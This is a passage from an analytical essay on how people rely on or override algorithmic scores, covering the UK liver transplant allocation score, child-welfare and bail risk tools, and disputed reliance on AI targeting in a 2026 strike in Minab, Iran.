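The predictions stop at five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. Within the five-year limit, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older one 4, so the older patient comes first.

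Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh found this pattern in the actual score. For patients aged 60 or over, median predicted survival was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, the medians were 861 days without a transplant and 1,573 days with one. The older group's median score was 1,317 and the younger group's was 706, although standard measures of disease severity did not differ by age.

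In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of longer follow-up data. A patient group warned in 2015 that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. It also makes predicted survival with a transplant nearly the same for most patients, so the score mainly reflects how soon they are likely to die without one.

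Putting the patients nearest to death first is a defensible policy. In BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant says that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list. But preventing these deaths is a different aim from gaining the most life-years, and the scheme promised both. The American score's preference for children is an explicit number that anyone can challenge, while the British score's preference for older patients is a by-product of missing data.

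BBC News reports that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60, up from about 40 days before the scheme. A consultant told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied, in a statement that Narayanan and colleagues print, that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and 285 more through other routes. Younger patients can therefore get a liver through the score, but judging whether they have a fair chance would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

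The score also overestimated how long patients with cancer would survive without a transplant. When Attia and colleagues added a small cancer to simulated patients with liver disease, the patients' predicted survival roughly doubled. During most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 58 per cent more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the estimates in October 2022.

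The effect on deaths has been modest. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, groups patients by the year they joined the list. In each group since 2018, between 6 and 12 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10 to 11 per cent in earlier groups. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

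A formal review of the scheme has finished. In its response, *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, welcomes draft recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life, let patients appeal and provide a tool for calculating scores. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work was moving to implementation under Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the critics who exposed the cancer error. The existing scheme remains in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in effect from October 2025.

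### When professionals can override a score

The patient at the centre of the *Financial Times* investigation found that doctors could not override the liver score. When people cannot override a score, their compliance doesn't show whether they trust it. Records from child-welfare offices and courts are more informative because staff there see a score and can override it.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor agrees not to open one.

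For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the data behind the scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw. The tool had changed screeners' decisions, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

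This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work, but the screeners heard the allegation and could look up the family's records themselves. A medic who sees only what a triage system shows her would have less chance of noticing a mistake.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) later analysed four years of decisions in the same county. Following the score alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, compared with 9 per cent under the workers' decisions. A smaller disparity does not show that each child received the right decision. Through interviews and observation in the county, Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that organisational pressure influenced how much workers relied on the tool.

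Judges in Kentucky have often departed from risk scores. A 2011 state law required them to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and made release without payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately without payment if judges had followed the recommendations, but fewer than a third were. Releases rose slightly after the law took effect, but the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits.

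People sometimes depart from a tool's recommendation because of their values rather than doubts about its prediction. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where a tool rated young defendants as high-risk because young people reoffend more often. Judges often gave them lenient sentences anyway. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think youth is a reason for mercy. Such a decision isn't evidence that the judge distrusts the tool.

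### What override rates can show

A low override rate may mean that people trust a system, but it may also mean that they have no time to check it, that their employer discourages overriding it, or that the system is usually right. Alex Albright's research on Kentucky suggests that recommendations also shield judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the official assessment recommended release, so she may follow a recommendation she doesn't believe.

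To tell warranted from unwarranted reliance, researchers need outcomes both for cases in which people followed the system and for cases in which they overrode it. Some of these outcomes can't be observed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge releases 80, of whom 8 reoffend, and detains the other 20. The court's records don't show how many of those 20 would have reoffended if released. If 10 would have, the judge was good at spotting danger that the tool had missed, but if only 2 would have, she did no better than choosing whom to detain at random.

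A second judge can help if the court assigns cases at random. Suppose she releases all 100 defendants in a comparable group. If 18 reoffend, about 10 of the first judge's 20 detainees would probably have reoffended too (18 − 8). If 10 reoffend, the estimate is about 2. Real groups differ by chance, so researchers need many more cases than this.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used differences between judges in this way in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. The average override rate would not show this difference, and banning overrides would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm.

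*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results for the machine from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing a judge the risk assessment did not significantly improve bail decisions, and the assessment alone would have done worse than the judge. The tools and courts in the two studies differ, so both results may be right, but neither supports a general rule about whether to follow the machine.

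Outcomes are less useful for resolving disagreements about priorities. If surgeons pass over the 16-year-old and give the transplant to the 69-year-old, later records can show how long each of them lived, but not whether youth should have been worth 18.9 points. For difficult decisions, a useful record would include the reason for each override, so that reviewers could distinguish factual corrections from differences in values.

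### Trust in military AI and the Minab strike

The US Air Force faces the same problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's future plans depend on whether airmen trust AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. These changes could increase the use of agents whether or not the agents are trustworthy. To calibrate trust, the Air Force would also need to record when operators overruled an agent and which of the two was right.

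A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The role of reliance on AI in the strike is disputed. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (*Newsweek*, November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

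Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. *The Next Web* reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public evidence is not enough to establish the cause.

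Outdated intelligence and over-reliance are separate explanations, although both could be true. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, an analyst working without AI could make the same mistake. Over-reliance would mean that people accepted a target they would have rejected after a proper check. Investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, what newer information was available, what checks people made, and how they handled Maven's other suggestions.

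The pace of the strikes is some evidence that targets were not properly checked, but it is not conclusive. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent over an hour on each. The number of reviewers and the time they took would therefore matter more than the total number of targets.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The laboratory evidence on doctors who accepted wrong advice supports their concern. A signature on a target list records that somebody approved it, but not whether that person had the time, information and authority to refuse.

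Matching Maven to a commander's values would not have corrected outdated intelligence, because whether a building is a school is a question of fact.
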